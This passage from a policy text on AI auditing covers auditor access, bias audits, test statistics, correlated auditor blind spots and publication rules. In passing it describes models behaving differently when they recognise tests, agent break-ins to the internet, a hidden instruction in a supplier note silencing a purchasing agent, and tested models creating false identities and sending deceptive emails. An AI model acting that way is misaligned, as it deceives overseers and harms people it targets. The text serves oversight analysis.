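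The July search also shows that genuine records can mislead if some are missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat this as a separate problem from tampering. They want every record that an audit relies on to show whether its collection finished, which larger set it came from, and what the collector left out and why. They describe one set of web records in which 74 files were exactly 8,388,608 bytes long because the collecting program stopped reading at that size. Nobody had altered those files, and a digital signature would have confirmed them as authentic, but each might have been only the first part of a page.

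### What companies may hold back

Companies have sound reasons to restrict an auditor. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without any safeguards, and a detailed account of how to bypass a filter would help attackers. Anthropic also considers information about its computing power and training commercially sensitive.

Some restrictions inconvenience the auditor without hiding much evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing arrangements from other industries, such as letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Company laptops serve a similar purpose, although auditors may not know who can see which files they open. Brundage and colleagues also propose having an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share. This is riskier because the auditor has to rely on the summary,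 which the company's own model may have written.

Other restrictions change what the auditor can conclude. METR's first assessment at OpenAI will cover only the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR may set its own priorities within that run. Even if METR found no problems there, readers would learn nothing about the other runs.

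Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could report it only with OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as a log. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and its reports will list the questions it could not assess. Those last two terms are worth copying into other contracts because they let readers tell whether an auditor found no problem or was unable to check.

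All of this access is voluntary. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests. From 2028, an Illinois act will require developers to give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but it does not say who decides what that includes when the two disagree.

### A bias test on 350 applicants

New York City's Local Law 144, the hiring law that requires a yearly bias audit, asks for almost no access. The auditor needs a table showing whom the tool selected, with each applicant's sex and race or ethnicity, and never has to see the software. Suppose a tool screened 350 people:

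| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 33 | 22% | 0.73 |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, so for women it is 22 / 30, or 0.73. This is below the 0.8 threshold in the federal four-fifths guideline. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. A full audit repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity and for combinations such as Hispanic women, though the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

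The law requires very little after such a result. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the selection rates and ratios, and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. It can then use the tool until the audit is a year old. Local Law 144 does not require the employer to explain the gap, fix the tool or test it again sooner. A rejected woman could still cite the published ratio in a claim under federal discrimination law.

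The ratio of 0.73 is also uncertain. If the tool had selected three more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80. With this many applicants, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about 9% of the time even if the tool treated men and women alike. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.51 to 1.06, which is consistent with both severe discrimination and none. Local Law 144 doesn't require the auditor to report an interval, so readers see a single number that seems conclusive.

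The city's rules allow an audit to combine records from several employers, which can hide a real difference between groups. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for nursing jobs. Overall, it selects 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, a perfect ratio of 1.0, even though women are selected at half the rate of men for engineering and the reverse is true for nursing.

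The test does not cover age or disability, although the applicants suing Workday allege age discrimination. It also misses people who never applied because an advertisement never reached them. It doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers, and a tool that chose applicants at random would usually do well on it. Nor can the table show why women did worse. An auditor who could run the software might submit the same CV twice, once with a two-year career break and once without, and see whether the score fell. That would give the employer something it could fix, but it would take more access than the law requires.

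### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several parts of them. An early review covered the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research, and nobody had publicly reported otherwise since the release.

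The same split between conclusion and evidence appeared in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered the August report's claim of low catastrophic risk from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The three METR reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced its new access terms, which did not apply to the review. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, although METR made some minor changes after Anthropic commented.

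Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case for low risk on several claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess is also that the risk is low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. Each new model is more capable, so limited ability offers less reassurance over time, which affects how long the conclusion will hold.

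They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much more information to work from in November. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa adds that METR relied on records and interviews, and neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models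 itself.

The question was how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, partly because AI now helps to build them. Most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. On a composite of many benchmarks, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

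The interviews and polls were harder to interpret. One researcher told METR that AI had led staff to try many ideas they would once have skipped as too slow to set up, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for a training run to finish, so improvement in the company's models may speed up by far less than that. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty.

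Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The agreement allowed METR to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR did so and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but wrote that readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

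Readers still learned that Anthropic's public and private statements differed. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR used the same private material in its separate review of whether Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold.

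October's review had little evidence and no redactions. November's assessment had much more evidence, but the public can't see most of it, probably because an auditor with deeper access sees more that a company wants to keep secret. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, but outsiders can't test it. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator or a regulator read the same unredacted evidence and state publicly whether it reaches the same conclusion. This would resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat and wouldn't reveal anything to Anthropic's competitors.

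### What a thousand clean tests can show

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot for help with a weapon 1,000 times and it refuses every time. The auditor still can't conclude that it always refuses. If the true chance of a failure in each test is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent tests is

(1 − *p*)^1000

The chance of seeing no failures falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, the auditor would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives a quick approximation of this limit.

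| Tests with no failures | Highest failure rate still allowed | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Whether a failure rate of 0.3% is acceptable depends on the harm. It is a nuisance if a customer-service chatbot gives the wrong refund date, but a disaster if a model with a million users a day gives real help with a weapon. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, an auditor would need millions of clean tests. For very rare and very serious failures, auditors therefore have to combine testing with other evidence, such as an examination of the safeguards that would stop a bad answer from reaching anyone.

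The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. An auditor that writes 100 requests and rewords each one ten times has 1,000 results. But if the model responds the same way to all ten versions of each request, those results amount to only 100 tests and are still consistent with a failure rate of about 3%. A report that gives only the total number of tests could overstate its evidence tenfold.

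Making the tests representative of real use is harder still. Unlike ordinary users, attackers search for the one phrasing that gets past a filter, and they can share it once they find it. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own risk report and concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaved well whenever it noticed that it was being tested, auditors could learn almost nothing from a million clean results about how it behaves the rest of the time. This is one reason for auditors to want records of real use as well as tests.

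Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of alignment, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. In her view, the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims. This is a strong objection to an auditor who states flatly that a model is safe. It applies less to METR's reviews, which gave a best guess and described how weak the evidence was, and hardly at all to checks on whether a company followed its own release rule.

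Even a well-supported conclusion goes out of date, and Brundage and colleagues warn that the configuration drift described earlier can make one misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For the chatbot, the report would name the version tested and the filters switched on, and the 0.3% figure would no longer apply once the company replaced either.

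### When the auditor makes the auditee's mistakes

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so AI systems now do part of the checking. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but Claude was judging its own behaviour, and a model may overlook in a transcript what it failed to notice when it acted. Anthropic doesn't attribute the first search's miss to this weakness, and the simpler explanation is that the search never covered the relevant transcripts.

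Ghanem and Al-Bander work out how much a shared blind spot would matter. Let *a* be the share of faults that the auditee misses and *b* the share that the auditor misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

*ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

Suppose the auditee and the auditor each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, ρ is 0 and both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1% of faults. If ρ is 0.5, the correlation adds 0.5 × 0.09 and the total is 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faults, the auditee misses 100. An independent auditor catches 90 of those and the correlated one only 45, although each would catch 90% of all faults if tested separately. If ρ is 1, the auditor catches none of the 100.

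Adding more auditors of the same kind barely helps. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that some faults are invisible to every system built on the same components, while each system misses the remaining faults at random. In the example above, about 5.3% of faults would be invisible to all of them, so even an unlimited number of similar auditors could only lower the joint miss rate from 5.5% to 5.3%. One unrelated auditor would lower it to 1%. The 5.3% limit is the worst case for that correlation, and the real limit could be lower.

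Buying the auditor's model from a different company may not be enough either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44. At that level, two models that each miss 10% of problems would both miss about 5%. The judges were rating AI-written text, not auditing, so the figure is only suggestive. For the most important checks, Ghanem and Al-Bander prefer a simple program that follows fixed rules and that anyone can rerun. Such a program can match invoices to orders or recount test scores, but it can't judge whether a safety manager has real authority.

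One calculation covers attacks in which someone hides an instruction in a supplier's note to stop an AI purchasing agent from flagging a problem. An outside audit firm using the same family of models as the agent would find and report about 9% of the cases the agent missed. A firm with unrelated tools and tamper-proof records would find and report about 77%. These figures depend on assumptions, including that 90% of misses within one model family have a common cause. Nobody has measured these rates in real audits.

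A human signature does not by itself solve the problem if the signer relies on the same tools. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, and Claude was one of the systems assessed. According to Bot Mutiny, METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for its November assessment and used them mostly for data analysis. The risk is small if the model only drew graphs and larger if it selected the records for auditors to examine, so an audit report should list which tasks the auditor gave to which model.

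People who check by hand share none of the auditee's software, but they can still overlook the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander point to an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict, because some inputs were hard for everyone. An experienced human auditor and an AI system may both miss a subtle fault for the same reason, and replacing the auditor's software would not help.

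## Publishing the findings

An auditor usually gives its report to the company it audited. Under most of the laws described so far, the company then prepares the public version. How much the public learns depends on what the company may remove and on whether an official who has seen the original can object.

### Who reads what in Illinois

Once the Illinois audits begin in 2028, a developer will have 30 days after receiving its report to post a "high-level summary" of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the removed text for five years.

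The state will struggle to enforce these limits because it gets the same redacted copy as the public. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and a report with far too much removed presumably doesn't comply. But the attorney general can't prove that a hidden paragraph contained no trade secret without knowing what was in it. A lawsuit might force the developer to hand over the original, though state lawyers would need grounds for suspicion before filing one. Their best source may be the developer's safety staff, whom the act protects if they report a violation.

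A developer can impose confidentiality terms on its auditor, so an auditor who thinks the public summary is slanted might have to keep quiet. The act's ban on misleading statements would prohibit a summary that presented a failed audit as a pass, but probably not one that left the worst finding for the last line.

Citizens can get little more by asking the state, because the act's exemption from public-records requests covers unredacted audit reports, the auditor's notes and working papers, reports of safety incidents, and assessments of risk from internal use. Even without such an exemption, public-records laws generally let agencies withhold trade secrets, but the agency usually has to release the rest of the document, and the person asking can have a court review its decision. When a statute exempts a whole category of documents, the court has little to decide except whether a document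 belongs to that category.

Legislators will get roughly the same information as the public. From January 2029, the state's emergency management agency must send them a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about safety incidents. The act doesn't require the report to include the number of audits that found problems.

### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require a yearly compliance audit of developers that have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The publication rules for this audit closely follow those in Illinois, except that a developer that redacts a document would also have to send the original to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

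Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need an adequacy assessment from a government-licensed private body at least every six months. The assessor would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer might still see a draft, but it could no longer decide what the government learns about the finished report. It would have 14 days to give the assessor a plan for fixing any problems, and the assessor would have another seven to judge whether the plan is good enough. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the original.

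The bill also allows challenges to redactions in these assessments. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has signed up to receive the reports, can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seems too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide and can read the original in private. A developer that publishes a report with improper redactions risks a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continues.

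Journalists and researchers cannot ask for such a review. The permitted grounds for redaction also include the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Since the assessment is largely about whether those mechanisms work, a developer could argue that many of the most important findings qualify. The developer may redact only what is "reasonably necessary", but the effect of that limit would depend heavily on how willing the Under Secretary was to refuse redactions.

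In one respect the federal bill allows less disclosure than the Illinois act. It exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials held by the Under Secretary from freedom-of-information requests, with no exception for the redacted versions. If an Illinois developer took its redacted report off its website, a citizen could ask the state for its copy, but the federal government could refuse a similar request under the bill.

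| | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act bill (adequacy assessments) | EU Digital Services Act | New York City hiring law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee | Full report | Full report | Full report | Full report |
| Regulator | Redacted copy | Full report, at the same time as the developer | Full report, with reasons for anything removed from the public version | No copy sent; can read employers' websites |
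| Legislature | Public version; yearly summary of incidents | Public version; yearly summary of incidents | Public version | Public version |
| Researchers and citizens | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Report without confidential material within three months | Summary before the employer uses the tool |

### What 391 employers posted

New York City's hiring law orders companies that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits, and relies on them to do it. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 students searched for the documents the law requires, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They checked 391 employers in October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about the tool.

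The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only software that "substantially assists" or replaces a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. If two employers used the same program and one said that its managers' opinions counted for more, only the other would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law had not required it.

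The audits that employers did post looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below the 0.8 guideline. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, fall below it. Several also had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The researchers knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although the employer may have stopped using the tool.

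Selective publication could produce this pattern even if every published number were correct. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If all 50 employers with good results publish, but only five of the 50 with bad results do, readers will find 55 reports and conclude that about 9% of tools have a problem, when the true figure is 50%.

Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad result. An employer with a biased tool breaks the hiring law itself only if it fails to publish the result. According to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), the fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the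 plaintiffs.

Even the published reports were hard to find. Students looking for an audit clicked through 19 pages on average, and only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were. The city keeps no central register. A register would have made audits easy for applicants to find. It would also have shown the city who had filed nothing, and an inspector would want to start with them.

The study has limits. Its sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. The law also changed the behaviour of at least one company, which told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

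### Checking the city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, later examined how well the city was enforcing the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one violation, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material.

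The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place. The department also had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

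This is account-giving in Bovens' sense, with the city answering to the Comptroller for its oversight of employers. It was possible partly because the employers' audits were public, so the Comptroller's staff could repeat the city's review without asking any company for permission. But the reviews covered only companies that had posted something, so they provide no information about employers that paid for an audit and hid it.

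### The published platform audits

In Europe, officials can compare the public version of an audit report with the original. Under Article 42 of the Digital Services Act, a very large platform must publish its audit report within three months of receiving it, together with its own risk assessment and its response to the auditor's recommendations. It may remove confidential information and anything that would endanger security or users, but it must send the Commission and the national regulator the complete report and its reasons for each removal. IEU Monitoring's *Q&A on audit reports under Digital Services Act* explains that the duty to publish starts in the second year in which the platform's obligations apply.

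Nineteen providers published their first audits at the end of 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Nearly all the work went to KPMG, Deloitte and EY. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* notes that many of these firms had existing relationships with the platforms. EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok, as *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) records. Only X and Wikipedia used other firms, hiring FTI Consulting and Holistic AI respectively.

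Almost every platform failed at least one part of its audit. In 2024, only Wikipedia's audit contained no negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second round, at the end of 2025, 21 of 23 services published their audit reports on schedule. Nineteen received negative overall opinions, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only Stripchat received a fully positive one.

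KPMG (2026) gives a much more cheerful picture of the same two rounds, in which negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% and positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. The two accounts are compatible if KPMG is counting conclusions about individual duties, as it almost certainly is. Under the EU's audit rules, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If an auditor judges 30 duties and each has an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of a report with none is

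0.94^30 ≈ 16%

so about 84% of platforms would get a negative opinion overall. A platform that missed one minor duty and a platform that ignored its worst risks can therefore end up with the same headline result, and a reader has to go through the individual conclusions to tell them apart. KPMG's figures don't show why negative conclusions became rarer. The platforms may have improved, or the auditors may have become more lenient, and KPMG is one of those auditors.

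Auditors also left gaps. An auditor that can't reach a conclusion issues a *disclaimer of opinion*, and KPMG found some of these in the first round. KPMG reports that Commission investigations still limited the overall conclusions in the second round. An auditor may reasonably hesitate to prejudge an open case, but the public then learns less about the subjects that worried the regulator.

FTI Consulting, by contrast, included unfavourable findings in its audit of X, on duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) presents the switch as X's alternative to acting on FTI's recommendations. X might have had other reasons, such as price, but the switch is what the reasoning about contract renewal in the chapter on paying auditors would predict. Publication didn't stop X from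 changing auditors, but it let outsiders see that the change came just after a critical report.

The public can read only the non-confidential versions. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) cites EY's 2024 audit of Pinterest, whose file name includes "with-Redactions". Readers can't judge how much the missing passages matter, but the rest is still useful. DSA Observatory points out that some reports disclose the benchmarks platforms defined for their own compliance. These can help a reader spot a platform that set itself an easy test, as the hypothetical developer Larkfield did with its virus questions.

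Publication has also given researchers new material. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, analyses the audits of nineteen platforms and search engines, after years of doubt about whether platforms' own data were complete. The Commission also planned workshops where platforms would present their risk assessments to national regulators and civil society groups, who could question the companies in person.

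### The case for secrecy

A company's security and commercial reasons for restricting an auditor apply even more strongly to publication, since attackers and rivals can read a public report. Publishing test questions could also ruin the test, because a developer's next model might learn the answers during training.

The argument that publication makes audits less candid is harder to assess. Engineers may tell an auditor less if their words could end up in a newspaper, and a company may commission a narrower audit if it expects to have to publish the result. Legal advice to employers in New York offers some support for this. DLA Piper suggests that they consider having outside lawyers review their existing bias audits under legal privilege, so that a court normally couldn't force them to disclose the review. This is sensible advice, but it means that an employer's frankest review of its hiring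 tool could be one that no applicant or regulator ever sees.

Legislators could reduce this problem with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it publishes honestly. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body had offered one to employers complying with the New York law. But a safe harbour might deprive a rejected applicant of the best evidence of discrimination. A narrower rule could stop regulators from seeking fines on the basis of a published audit while the company fixes the problem the audit found, but leave applicants free to sue.

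Security and trade secrets usually justify removing details rather than whole findings. Suppose an auditor discovers that Larkfield's filter on virus questions was off for nine days because an employee changed a setting, and that one way of rewording a question still gets past it. The public needs to know that the filter failed, for how long, and whether Larkfield has fixed it. The name of the setting and the wording of the question would help attackers, so Larkfield could remove those two details and publish the rest.

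A law can discourage unjustified redactions by requiring companies to give a separate reason for each one, which makes it harder to cite "cybersecurity" for details that have nothing to do with it. The European and federal approaches are much stronger than Illinois's because an official can read the unredacted report and check those reasons. The concern that disclosure makes people less candid is a weak argument against showing the full report to an official in confidence, although engineers may fear a regulator who can impose fines more than they fear a journalist.

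A standard summary would help too. Neither Illinois nor the federal bill defines a "high-level summary", so a developer could fill one with praise for its own safety culture. A required form could list which models the auditor examined, what it requested and didn't receive, what failed and how seriously, what the company has since fixed, and how much of the report is missing. METR's table of the evidence it could and could not discuss in its November assessment of Anthropic is a partial model. New York's law, despite its faults, specifies what the summary must contain, which is why Wright and colleagues could combine 386 ratios from different auditors' reports. The auditor should fill in the form, and it should include space for free text because a form can miss an unusual problem.

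### Government testing can be secret too

Direct government testing avoids the private auditor's confidential contract, but it doesn't guarantee openness. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a framework for voluntary testing of AI models before release. The White House reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others on 4 August and had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

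Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a "national-security risk", although a source said that neither term was clearly defined. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests used may be classified. Several groups of officials share the review, so a legislator wouldn't know whom to summon if it went wrong. Some developers couldn't tell whether the framework applied to them, because it seemed to leave out models whose weights anyone can download.

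The government has a reasonable case for classifying some details of its model reviews. If it published its tests for cyberattack skills, developers could train a model to do badly on them and foreign governments would learn what American officials fear. But this doesn't explain why the public can't know which kinds of model the government reviews or who reviews them. The White House gave no clear reason. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The process may also be less voluntary than it looks. Forlini reports that in June the government used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models off the market, then worked with the company on their security before their release.

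Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The bill would make more public than the White House did, but it would let the agency refuse every freedom-of-information request for the assessments it receives.

Public testers can be very open when they choose to be. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, including creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. Nolan reports that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards. The disclosure was embarrassing for both the institute and the developers, but other testers could learn from the mistake.

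Governments also use AI, and can be as hard to check as private employers. City & State (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to disclose which AI tools they use. A spokesperson for the city's technology office pointed out that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. The list may well be growing because agencies are reporting more honestly, but nobody outside the agencies can tell how many tools are missing from it.

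## Licensing and inspecting the auditors

Readers of a published audit can rarely tell whether the auditor did the work it describes. A public authority can find out, if it has the power to open the auditor's files and repeat some of the tests. When a legislature delegates auditing to private firms, most of its remaining control comes from its power over those firms.

An authority can test auditors before they start work and license only those that pass. It can leave that test to an accreditation body, but then someone has to check the accreditor. Once an auditor is working, the authority can inspect its files to see whether the evidence supports its conclusions, have someone else repeat part of the audit, and revoke the licence if the work is bad. Entry tests look weak on their own. Gujarat made its pollution auditors recertify every two years, and they still falsely reported about 29% of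 readings as compliant.

### The idea of a licensed private regulator

The best-known proposal for AI is *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It suggests that a government should set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would judge each private regulator by whether its clients achieved the outcome.

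Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes a version of this under the name "independent verification organization", or IVO. SB 813, a 2025 California bill that did not pass, would have let the state designate such bodies and given the developers they certified some protection from lawsuits.

The scheme depends on the government being able to observe the outcome, as it can by counting car crashes. It can't wait for enough AI catastrophes to show a trend. If the outcome can't be observed for years, private regulators may compete on leniency, as New York's emissions-testing garages did.

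### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill introduced in July 2026, would make IVOs compulsory for the largest developers. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that rise with the size of the developer. Two of them involve outside auditors:

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
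|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers, in addition to the compliance audit |
| Question | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards good enough? |
| Who may do it | Any competent outsider without a financial interest in the developer | An IVO with a federal licence |
| How often | Yearly | At least every six months |
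| Penalty for a careless auditor | None in the bill | Loss of licence |

The compliance tier closely resembles the Illinois audit. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", but no official keeps a list of competent auditors or can remove an auditor from one. The fines in that part of the bill apply only to developers.

The IVO has the harder job of judging a developer's safeguards. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, these are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of that disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, which makes the expected loss $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 1 in 200, which makes it $50 billion. Nobody can yet estimate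 such probabilities to within a factor of five, so two honest IVOs could easily disagree. The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even if the people who benefit from it are not the ones at risk.

### Getting a licence

An applicant would submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. The plan has to set out:

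- the benchmarks and methods the applicant will use to judge a developer;
- how it will prescribe corrective action and check that the developer takes it;
- how it will keep its methods up to date as models change;
- which subcontractors it will use;
- the technical qualifications of everyone doing the work.

The Under Secretary can grant a licence only after finding that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Expert panels may advise on particular risks, but a public official approves the method, which no one does in Illinois. For example, the Under Secretary could refuse a licence to an IVO that planned to test for biological weapons risk by asking the hypothetical developer Larkfield's 200 virus questions once each and counting refusals as wrong answers.

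Independence from the whole industry is a stricter standard than independence from one client, but it will be difficult to meet. The developer still chooses its IVO, and the bill creates no fund to pay for the work, so an IVO's income would come mostly from AI companies. For the compliance audit, the bill bans financial interests between auditor and developer, as well as fees that depend on results. These bans don't extend to IVOs. Instead, the bill requires the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules for them, which could be stronger or weaker.

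The bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence, which leaves a serious gap in the timetable. The Under Secretary must issue licensing rules within 180 days of enactment, but very large developers don't need an IVO until a year after the first licence is granted. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the rules would be due by 28 August. If the first licence followed on 1 January 2028, these developers could wait until 1 January 2029 to hire an IVO. An administration that disliked the system could stop the upper tier from ever starting by licensing nobody. If it licensed just one IVO, every very large developer might have to hire the same firm.

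### From a bad finding to an order

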